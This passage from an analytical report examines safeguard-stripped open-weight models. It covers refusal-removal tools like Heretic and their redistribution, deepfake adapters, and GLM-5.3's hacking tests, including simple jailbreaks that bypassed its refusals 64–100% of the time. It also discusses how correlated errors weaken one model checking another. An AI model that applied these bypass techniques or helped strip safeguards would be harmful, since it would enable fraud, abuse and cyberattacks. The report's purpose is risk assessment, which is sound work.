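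The evidence that Heretic brought in new producers is weaker. 10a Labs credits it with expanding their number from about 640 to over 1,055, a gain of 415, but the company's other figures don't support that. Heretic users made about 183 models a month, or about 820 in total. At 4.6 models each, that is about 180 people. Even if all of them were new, more than half of the newcomers used a different method or left no trace of using Heretic. At the earlier rate of 29 new producers a month, about 130 would have arrived anyway. Heretic brought in some new people, probably fewer than 200 identifiable from the labels, and greatly increased how much each of them produced. They remain a tiny fraction of Hugging Face's users.

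### How models turn into copies

A single model can spread far beyond its maker. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned one from the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of models with their safeguards removed. The creator built it from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Redistributors then posted 73 compressed versions on Hugging Face, apparently without coordinating with Venice. On GitHub, 77 projects use either this model or Venice's paid service, including coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot made for criminals. Venice also sells a model modified with Heretic, a hobbyist's free tool.

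Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the number varies widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from the account huihui-ai, or more than nine each. The remaining originals have fewer than two copies each on average.

Only 24% of producers also repackage models. Most copies come from people who remove no safeguards themselves, and three accounts made 52% of them:

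- mradermacher posted 2,905 copies, or 36% of the total. It describes itself as a team and takes public requests, of which there have been about 3,000.
- Triangle104 posted 936 and chose many of its models by looking for terms such as "uncensored".
- RichardErkhov posted 364, a small part of a collection of more than 26,000 models. Its owner seems to convert almost anything and identifies as a member of mradermacher's team, so the work may be even more concentrated than the three names suggest.

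Downloads are concentrated too. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts received 60.6% of all downloads of safeguard-stripped models, and mradermacher alone received 21.5%. Together, the 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, compared with 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen model.

10a Labs argues that copying makes these models very hard to remove, because deleting an original leaves its copies in other accounts, in other file formats and on other sites. Lin and colleagues had already found that a third of the models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. The argument is convincing for popular models but less so for obscure ones. Many originals may have no copies even though the average is 2.4 copies per original, and one account may have made several copies of the same model.

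Triangle104's account and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the team had collected its data, which provided a partial test of what happens when an account is lost. 10a Labs says the models still exist as copies elsewhere but doesn't say how many of them were preserved. Losing mradermacher would remove far more models at once, which is why the study describes redistribution as the narrowest point in the supply chain. Others could take over the work, though, since compressing a model requires no special skill. Heretic also makes the originals replaceable. As long as the base model is available, someone can make a new version in minutes, even if no copy of the old one survives.

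### Why applications grew before the tool existed

The team also searched GitHub for software built on models stripped of their safeguards. Out of 44,705 candidates, it identified 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to such a model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing programs.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before Heretic. Someone writing an application needs one suitable model that is easy to install, and several already existed. The Dolphin models, for example, were in the library of Ollama, a program that downloads a model and runs it on the user's computer with one command. 499 of the applications, or 30%, use Dolphin models. In their installation instructions, 43% of the applications mention Ollama and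 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

10a Labs concludes that easy installation matters more to applications than the number of models available. The timing rules out Heretic as the cause of the earlier growth, and Dolphin's popularity shows that most developers had little need for new models. The evidence that Ollama caused the growth is weaker. Coding agents also spread in 2025 and made small applications of every kind quicker to write. It would help to compare this growth with that of applications that run ordinary models through Ollama. If those grew just as fast, the increase would have little to do with safeguards.

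A tool can multiply the supply of models without safeguards while having much less effect on their use. A developer who is happy with Dolphin gains little when hundreds more of these models appear in a month. Heretic could matter more when a much stronger base model comes out, because it shortens the wait for a version without refusals.

Most of these applications attracted little attention. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, or roughly seven each. The team classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Its definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards, which could include lawful erotica. The collection contains 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all of those counted as malicious, at least 145 of the 411 must come from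 other categories. The 25% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of applications used by criminals, who could use some of the ambiguous programs just as well.

### What makers and users want

Weidmann defends Heretic on principle. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may say, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He told Stokel-Walker that Heretic turns a model into "an answering machine". In his view, a model is like a search engine, and some people will use it for crime because it is a tool.

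Many users have similar complaints and more everyday purposes. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, analysed 134 discussions from r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members called commercial safety filters "paternalistic" and compared a restricted model to a knife too dull to cut. They used uncensored models to write horror stories and for erotic role-play, which some defended as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. They tended to dismiss the risk of misuse, arguing that bad actors will exist whatever models are available. The discussions date from March 2023 to January 2025, so these motives were common well before Heretic. Members also valued privacy, steady performance and low running costs, which they could get by running an ordinary open-weight model at home with its refusals intact.

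Some professional uses depend on a model that doesn't refuse. Security researchers study attacks to prevent them, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot, according to experts NPR interviewed.

Criminals also want models without safeguards. In research that predates Heretic, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Members mainly wanted the models for erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots and shared the scripts to do it. Later, when a user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get an AI model to help with scam calls, another user recommended Heretic.

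A model's description often doesn't make clear which group it is for. Stokel-Walker found one on Hugging Face advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity", a phrase that legitimate testers use for authorised attacks on a client's systems. Its makers also said they had tested it by generating working ransomware.

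## What harm adapted models have done

To judge how much harm easier fine-tuning has caused, researchers need to isolate the harm that would not have happened without it. Counting adapted models does not measure this, because someone may download a safeguard-stripped model to write a horror story, and a criminal who uses one for a scam might have run the same scam anyway. The evidence of additional harm is strong for sexual deepfakes, but recent and disputed for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, it consists of laboratory-style tests of what models can answer.

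### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it.

Under their framework, an analyst should name a specific threat and describe the existing risk and defences before presenting evidence that open models increase that risk. The analyst should also consider how easily society could adapt its defences, and state any assumptions.

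The result depends on what the model is compared with. Releasing a model's weights may add risk, and so may the changes people make to it afterwards. Suppose 100 people try to get an AI model's help with a crime. The table shows how many succeed in two imaginary cases, one where the developer's safeguards are weak and one where they are strong.

| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
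| Succeed without the open model | 10 | 10 |
| Succeed with the model as released | 25 | 10 |
| Succeed once someone removes the safeguards | 30 | 30 |
| Added by release alone | 15 | 0 |
| Added by modification | 5 | 20 |

Both cases have the same outcome, but modification accounts for a quarter of the added crime in one and all of it in the other. Easier fine-tuning would account for a smaller share than modification does in either case if a few experts would have made and posted the same modified model anyway.

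### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image of an identifiable person. A general image generator can often draw a film star because its training data included many pictures of the star, but it cannot draw a particular schoolteacher from her name. A LoRA adapter trained on photographs of her lets the generator draw her. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), training such an adapter can take as few as 20 images, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes.

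The team searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, and found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Their subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the roughly 2,000 models the team analyzed more closely, 96% depicted women. New models of identifiable people appeared faster after August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a stronger open image generator.

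These figures measure the supply of tools, not the number of fake images or victims. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run any of the models. They looked for sexual intent in the models' names, tags and descriptions, and found it in many. Other models may have had innocent uses. The closer analysis, for example, counted a model of the television character Walter White as a deepfake of the actor Bryan Cranston. But Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so makers had a reason to keep that purpose out of their descriptions. The count also excludes models that people trade privately.

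Surveys provide some evidence of victims. Hawkins and colleagues cite research in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers reported experience of a sexually explicit deepfake. The surveys do not show which tools made the images, and some probably came from simple "undressing" apps whose users never handled a LoRA adapter.

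People made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before adapted models existed, so the marginal risk comes from the reduction in time and skill required. If a skilled editor needs 30 minutes for one convincing fake, a hundred would take 50 hours. Training a LoRA adapter takes 15 minutes, and if each image then takes 10 seconds, a hundred take about 17 minutes more. The whole job takes roughly half an hour and requires no artistic skill.

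Most users do not even need to train a model. The study's totals work out at

15,000,000 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 430 downloads per model.

One person who learns to fine-tune can supply an adapted model to hundreds of people who have not learned, because those who download it need only a program that runs the file. Growth in the number of people who fine-tune models therefore understates the spread of this harm.

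Someone who wants a model that nobody has posted can also pay for one. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines "bounties" on Civitai, which are public requests with a reward in the site's virtual currency. Of the 4,847 bounties collected from October 2023 to January 2025, 2,936 (61%) were for a LoRA adapter, which buyers could use to make pictures themselves. That was about twice as many as were for finished images.

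The team confirmed that 323 of the bounties, or 6.7%, sought deepfakes. These requests disproportionately targeted female celebrities, and some were openly sexual despite Civitai's rules. The true number could be higher. GPT-4.1 refused to process the most explicit images, so the researchers searched only the titles and descriptions of bounties that Civitai had rated as adult material, and may have missed requests that identified the target only in a photograph.

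Across the marketplace, 20% of requesters accounted for about half of the bounties, and deepfake requests were even more concentrated. Removing the most active accounts might therefore noticeably reduce the paid trade, but it would do less about models that are already free to download.

DeVerna also criticised Civitai in MIT Technology Review (2026) for teaching its users how to use these tools as well as hosting them. The criticism is fair when applied to a site that knew what many of its users were making. But lessons in training a model on a face are generally hard to restrict, because the steps are the same whether the face is the user's own or someone else's.

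In May 2025 Civitai banned all depictions of real people, which it had previously allowed if the images were suitable for work and the use was non-commercial. The old rule required moderators to judge what a model was for, and a maker could evade it by writing an innocent description. The new rule only requires them to recognise that a model depicts a real person. Both studies collected their data before the change, so neither measures its effect. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had re-posted more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, which suggests that the ban made many models harder to find but did not eliminate them. Civitai also could not delete copies on people's own computers.

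### What GLM-5.3 can do

The strongest recent evidence about hacking concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI). Z.ai announced it in August 2026 and warned that it could find and exploit security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave selected security partners early access and delayed the public release of the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the model.

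In one of Anthropic's own tests, published on 29 September, GLM-5.3 produced working browser exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a browser) in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, produced 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. The 1.5-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the two models were about equally good at this task.

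In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's account of the tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, although it also helps defenders. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is a reason to look for independent evidence. In an assessment published on 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

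A test by the research group Epoch AI came closer to a real attack. When Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixes a security flaw, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. An attacker can study the code to find the flaw, then attack people who still have the old version. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each new version of Firefox came out. The model successfully attacked all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a malicious page would have been enough to let an attacker read files on the user's computer.

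Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The team spent over $100,000 on its Firefox work, including preparation such as building a realistic offline environment and running preliminary tests. The most recent attacks also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch reported it, so the same approach should now be harder.

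The results for Google's Chrome conflict. In Anthropic's tests, a lighter version of the model assembled a reliable Chrome attack for $20.40, according to the French AI news site Le Fil IA (2026), which published a machine-written summary of an article in The Decoder. Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on Chrome without success. The two teams probably set different tasks, since exploiting a known flaw takes much less work than finding a new way into the current version. Neither figure is a good estimate of the cost of attacking a real victim.

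Longer operations are also harder for the model. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would hinder criminals as well as legitimate users.

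The marginal risk depends on what attackers could already use, and closed models reached similar levels earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

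GLM-5.3 could still be harmful even though a better closed model existed. Anthropic had released that model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. For a criminal without access to it, the fairer comparison is between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. GLM-5.3 therefore improved on a tool that attackers already had, and the Firefox results suggest that the improvement was important.

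### Weak safeguards and later changes

Little of the danger in these tests came from people modifying GLM-5.3 after its release. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Ament and colleagues described their work to the model as a security exercise, as an attacker could also have done, and met no refusals from Z.ai or any other company hosting it.

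Versions with the restrictions removed were nevertheless circulating by the end of September, according to Le Fil IA. They can add only a little to what the original allows. Even if a trick works just 64% of the time, an attacker can try again, and if the attempts are independent the chance that three in a row fail is

0.36³ ≈ 0.047.

By retrying, the attacker would get through about 95% of the time without changing the model's parameters. A modified model removes the need to retry and may behave more consistently during a job that lasts many hours, but these are conveniences more than new abilities.

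This case resembles the weak-safeguards column in the table above, and it doesn't show that modification is harmless. If Z.ai had trained the model to refuse reliably, people would have had a much stronger reason to remove the refusals, which tools such as Heretic can do quickly. Better safety training would probably have delayed misuse somewhat and shifted responsibility for it from the original release to the modified copies. It might have prevented far less harm than the 64% to 100% figure implies, because that figure measures only how easily people can misuse the unmodified model.

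Fine-tuning may matter more as a way to make a model better at hacking. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Part of the later training was practice at finding vulnerabilities. The gains in hacking therefore came from further training rather than new pretraining, and Z.ai achieved them within about two months of releasing GLM-5.2.

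Z.ai is a large developer with its own specialists, so its success does not show that a small criminal group could do the same. But the practice method is publicly known, and rented services now offer reinforcement learning on very large open-weight models. A group that trained a model this way on stolen or rented hardware would gain abilities that removing refusals cannot provide. None of the tests above involved such a model.

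### Whether attacks followed

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to the warnings about GLM-5.3. He pointed out that more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

The observation is a useful check on predictions of immediate disaster. Its weight depends on how often investigators could identify the model behind an attack. Victims usually see the intruder's commands and the missing data, and a model that the intruder runs privately leaves no record with its developer. Suppose that investigators could trace one serious attack in 20 to the model that helped with it. If N attacks had taken place, the chance of tracing none of them would be about

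e^(−N/20),

which falls to 5% only when N reaches 60. Under that assumption, a month without an attribution rules out hundreds of serious attacks but not a few dozen. If investigators could trace half of them, the chance would be 0.5^N, and the same silence would rule out anything above about four.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast of 25 October, Lambert (2026) and Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open models and cyber risk. They were responding to a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October", including flaws in the software-development platform GitLab. On 29 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions. The next day, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described Black October as the moment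 when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise.

These events do not settle the dispute about adapted models. The people who find and disclose flaws are often defenders who want them fixed, and Lambert took the strain on security teams partly as a sign that the system was working. Lambert also noted that cryptocurrency companies had suffered large thefts for years before GLM-5.3. To count any of this as harm from a modified model, investigators would need to show that attackers used one and that it helped them do something they could not have done with the original model or ordinary hacking tools.

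The best-known cases of criminals and spies using AI to run attacks did not require open-weight or modified models. In an extortion campaign and an espionage campaign that Anthropic documented, the attackers used its hosted model, Claude. But Anthropic could report these cases because the activity passed through its servers, so the record is bound to contain more misuse of hosted models than of privately run ones.

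Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals would gain most from a private model that helps a little with everything, because most of the criminal economy does not depend on any single difficult task. They could use such a model to manage teams of hacking agents without a company monitoring them. If Saxe is right, the harm would be more break-ins of familiar kinds, each too ordinary to attract a careful investigation, and a search for serious attacks attributed to one model would miss it. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because cybercrime also rises and falls for other reasons.

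There is better evidence that criminals want modified models than of what they have done with them. Discussions on underground forums establish demand and some use, but not how many victims there were or how many would have escaped harm if the models had still refused harmful requests.

### Biological weapons

No biological attack involving an adapted AI model is publicly known. The evidence about this risk comes from tests OpenAI ran in 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, to find out how dangerous other people could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls the method malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers gathered tasks related to creating a biological threat and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, giving it access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve competition puzzles in which a player breaks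 into a test system to find hidden text.

A maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level that the company rated as "High" risk in both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open-weight models, the tuned model may have slightly raised biological capability but did not substantially advance what was available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

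OpenAI's specialists knew the model better than anyone else and had resources that few attackers could match. If they could make it only slightly more dangerous than its open competitors, a beginner with a tutorial was unlikely to do much better at the time. Browser access also matters because it lets a model recover some of the hazardous biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

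OpenAI had a commercial interest in the test, since it wanted to release the model it was evaluating. The test also measured only the model's answers. A model could score well on questions about a pathogen without enabling anyone to grow it, or it might give someone in a laboratory useful help that the questions didn't cover. For both reasons, the scores may differ from the actual risk, though they still have some value.

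Part of the conclusion, that gpt-oss added little, is better supported now than it was in August 2025, because people who want a capable open-weight model have better ones to choose from. CAISI found that one of these, GLM-5.2, has overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025.

The reassurance that open-weight models remain below o3 even after malicious training no longer holds in general. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, and its result does not transfer to stronger models that other companies have trained on different data. Marginal comparisons have a further weakness here. If every new release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total keeps growing. Ten successive increases of 10% would multiply the risk by

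1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

OpenAI's cyber test shows how quickly such a conclusion can become outdated. In August 2025, a version of gpt-oss that specialists had trained to hack scored below o3. By September 2026, an unmodified open-weight model was producing browser exploits about as often as a model that Anthropic had restricted because of that ability. Biology may not follow the same path, because laboratory work is slow and a computer cannot check the results as easily. But an equally current answer for biology would require repeating the malicious fine-tuning with the strongest open-weight models of 2026 and comparing them with what was available just before their release.

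### Why the three harms differ

| | Sexual deepfakes | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Very little to train a model, and less to download one | Some preparation and technical judgement, though less than before | Substantial laboratory skill |
| Evidence of real harm | Strong evidence of tools and victims, but weak evidence linking particular victims to particular tools | Successful attacks in tests, and little public evidence linking real attacks to adapted models | No known attack |
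| Share owed to easier fine-tuning | Large for models of particular people | Small so far for GLM-5.3 | Unknown, with no real cases to measure |

Much of the difference comes from the number of steps between the model's output and the injury. A sexual deepfake does harm as soon as someone shares it, and the victim may suffer even if everyone knows that it is fake. A hacker has to find a target, break in, avoid detection and turn the access into money. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials, produce the agent, test it and release it. If an attack has five independent steps and each succeeds half of the time, the whole attack succeeds in

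0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

of attempts. A model that made one step certain would double this to about 6%, and the other four steps would still defeat most attackers. A capable agent could help with several of a hacker's steps, which is why Saxe's concern about broad assistance deserves attention, but it cannot yet do the physical work of a laboratory.

Fine-tuning's share of the harm is also likely to change. It may already be shrinking for deepfakes, because newer image editors can copy a face from a photograph the user supplies, without any training. Fewer people would then need a LoRA adapter to produce the same abuse, so a decline in downloads of these adapters would not necessarily mean fewer victims. The share could grow for hacking if developers strengthen the safeguards on their open-weight models, because more of the people who want to misuse those models would have to modify them first.

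## Whether more participants make the AI ecosystem more resilient

Many supporters of open-weight models argue that an ecosystem with thousands of participants is safer than one that depends on a few companies. If one model fails, people can switch to another, and the more people examine a model, the sooner someone should find its flaws. This argument combines several claims about ecosystem resilience, the ability of the whole set of models, makers and users to limit, survive and repair failures. Researchers can test each claim separately:

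- Varied failures: do different models fail at different times, or all at once?
- Discovery: do more participants find more flaws?
- Repair: do fixes reach the copies that people actually use?
- Continuity: can users carry on when a provider withdraws?
- Coverage: does anyone make models safe for people whom large developers neglect?

Wider access to fine-tuning helps most clearly with continuity and, to a lesser extent, coverage. It does much less to make models fail in different ways, because so many people fine-tune the same few base models.

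### Ten clinics and one flaw

Suppose that ten clinics each run their own fine-tuned model, and that each model has a 5% chance of failing seriously in a given year, for example by giving dangerous advice about doses. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten clinics fail in the same year is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³,

or about one in ten trillion. Now suppose that the clinics all inherited one flaw from the same base model, and that the flaw has a 5% chance of causing trouble that year. Either every clinic fails or none does.

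| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one clinic fails | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The expected number of failures is the same whether the ten clinics' models fail independently or together, so a regulator who looked only at the average clinic would see no difference. Independent failures are usually better for patients, because if one clinic has to switch off its model, the other nine can help.

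Variety protects against accidents that would otherwise happen everywhere at once, but it can make deliberate misuse easier, because someone who wants help with a crime needs only one model that will give it. If each of the ten models has a 5% chance of agreeing to help, a person who can try them all has a 40% chance of finding a willing one when the models behave independently, compared with 5% when they all behave alike.

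Real models fall between these extremes, and even a small shared risk removes most of the protection. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shared flaw that makes every clinic's model fail, and that the models otherwise fail independently, just often enough to keep each clinic's total risk at 5%. The chance that all ten fail is now about 1%, which is 100 billion times higher than under full independence. With a hundred clinics, it would still be about 1%, because adding participants who use the same base model does not reduce the shared risk.

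The risk that all the clinics fail together is also easy to underestimate, because the correlation between any two clinics' failures is only 0.19 in the 1% case. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails together. In its test of 67 models from 21 providers, all 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairs predicted 2.3%.

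The result depended on the kind of test. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, every model failed on 10 of them, so some of the apparent variety probably came from lucky guesses. These tests measure whether answers are correct, not whether they are safe, and a question that 67 models get wrong may have a mistake in its answer key. They still show that having many developers does not guarantee that one model will succeed where the others fail.

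### When many decisions depend on one algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that both firms share. The algorithm is more accurate than either human, so both firms adopt it, yet the two hires can be worse overall than if both firms had kept their human evaluators.

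A made-up example shows how this can happen. Two good candidates and one bad one apply. A human evaluator ranks the bad candidate first 20% of the time and second 30% of the time. The algorithm does so 14% and 35% of the time, respectively, so it makes fewer bad first choices.

- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list. One firm gets the bad candidate in 14% + 35% = 49% of cases.
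- If each firm uses its own evaluator, the firm that goes first makes a bad hire 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, one good and one bad candidate remain, and the other firm's evaluator prefers the bad one 35% of the time. The total is 20% + 80% × 35% = 48%.

Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival chooses. But when both firms use the same list, the one that hires second repeats any mistake in it, while an independent evaluator would assess the candidates separately.

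The result applies most directly to fine-tuned models that rank job applicants or borrowers, where organisations choose from the same pool. It does not show that a clinic's letters get worse because another clinic uses the same base model. Even in hiring, the harm may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related theoretical model and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

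Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without work whether employers share one algorithm or use a variety. They accept that several equally good algorithms contain more information than one, but note that a single system could combine them, if that were practical. They also argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes follow directly from its ranking.

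That advantage depends on having someone who can correct the algorithm everywhere. A company that hosts one model for ten clinics can do so. If the clinics have each downloaded and fine-tuned the same base model, they may share its flaws with no one able to repair all ten copies.

### What derivative models inherit

Sharing a base model does not automatically make derivatives fail together. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, compared how often several models failed the same person with how often this would happen by chance:

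H = observed rate of joint failure ÷ product of the models' separate failure rates.

A value of 1 means that joint failures are as common as they would be if the models failed independently. In one set of experiments, the team trained models for different tasks, such as predicting a person's income and health insurance, on records of either the same people or different people from the same population. The models were about equally accurate, but those that shared records generally had more joint failures. Newcomers who fine-tune different base models on the same popular dataset could therefore still produce models with the same faults.

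The results for shared base models were mixed. On two image tasks, models that the team trained from scratch failed together more often than models built on a shared base called CLIP. With both images and text, joint failures were more common when the team trained only a small classifier on top of the unchanged base model than when they fine-tuned the whole model. These models were much smaller than today's chatbots, so the experiments are better evidence that the inheritance of failures from a base model varies than of how much to expect now.

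A later experiment separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning in language models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pretrained models and the fine-tuning datasets normally used with them, then trained each model on each dataset. They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from fine-tuning. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

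The groups overlapped substantially, so pretraining did not determine everything, and a cognitive bias is not necessarily a safety problem. Attacks provide more direct evidence. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which prompts optimised to defeat a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts optimised on unrelated models did. An attacker could therefore download the base model a clinic used, develop an attack on it, and then use that attack on the clinic's private derivative without having seen it.

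Refusals are less stable, since they varied widely among public derivatives of the same base model. People who want harmful help can therefore choose models with weak refusals, and the weaknesses that derivatives inherit let one attack work on many models.

### Similar mistakes from different base models

Using several base models instead of one makes shared failures less likely, but by less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. Having the same architecture (the same general design, though not necessarily any of the same parameters) raised this agreement by about 8 percentage points, and having the same developer raised it by about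 7. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers, so errors could become more alike as models improve.

The team also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each picked their quarter independently at random, only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement between models may be justified, because firms advertising the same job should often reject the same unsuitable people.

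Other tests had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That evidence is weaker because sensible forecasters are all wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

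Shared errors matter for safety because developers often use one model to check another. Suppose that two models judge whether claims are true, and that they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, the share that both accept is 4% when their errors are independent and 9.8% when their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. If the correlation instead stays at 0.36 but both models improve so that each accepts only 15% of false claims, the share falls to 6.8%.

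Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much the same in 15 open-weight models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. When one model is used to check another, the checker's accuracy may matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

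### Whether many eyes can find a flaw

The July 2026 open letter claims that many people can find and fix flaws, which is an old argument for open-source software. A programmer who reads the source code can notice a missing password check, point to the line and propose a correction that others can read.

A model's weights are public in a different sense, because no single number in them contains an instruction to give dangerous advice. People mostly look for flaws by running the model and studying what it does, so the number of different tests matters more than the number of people with a copy. Suppose that a flaw appears in one test out of 1,000. If 1,000 people each choose a test at random, the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw is

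1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If they all run the same popular benchmark, it is 0.1%.

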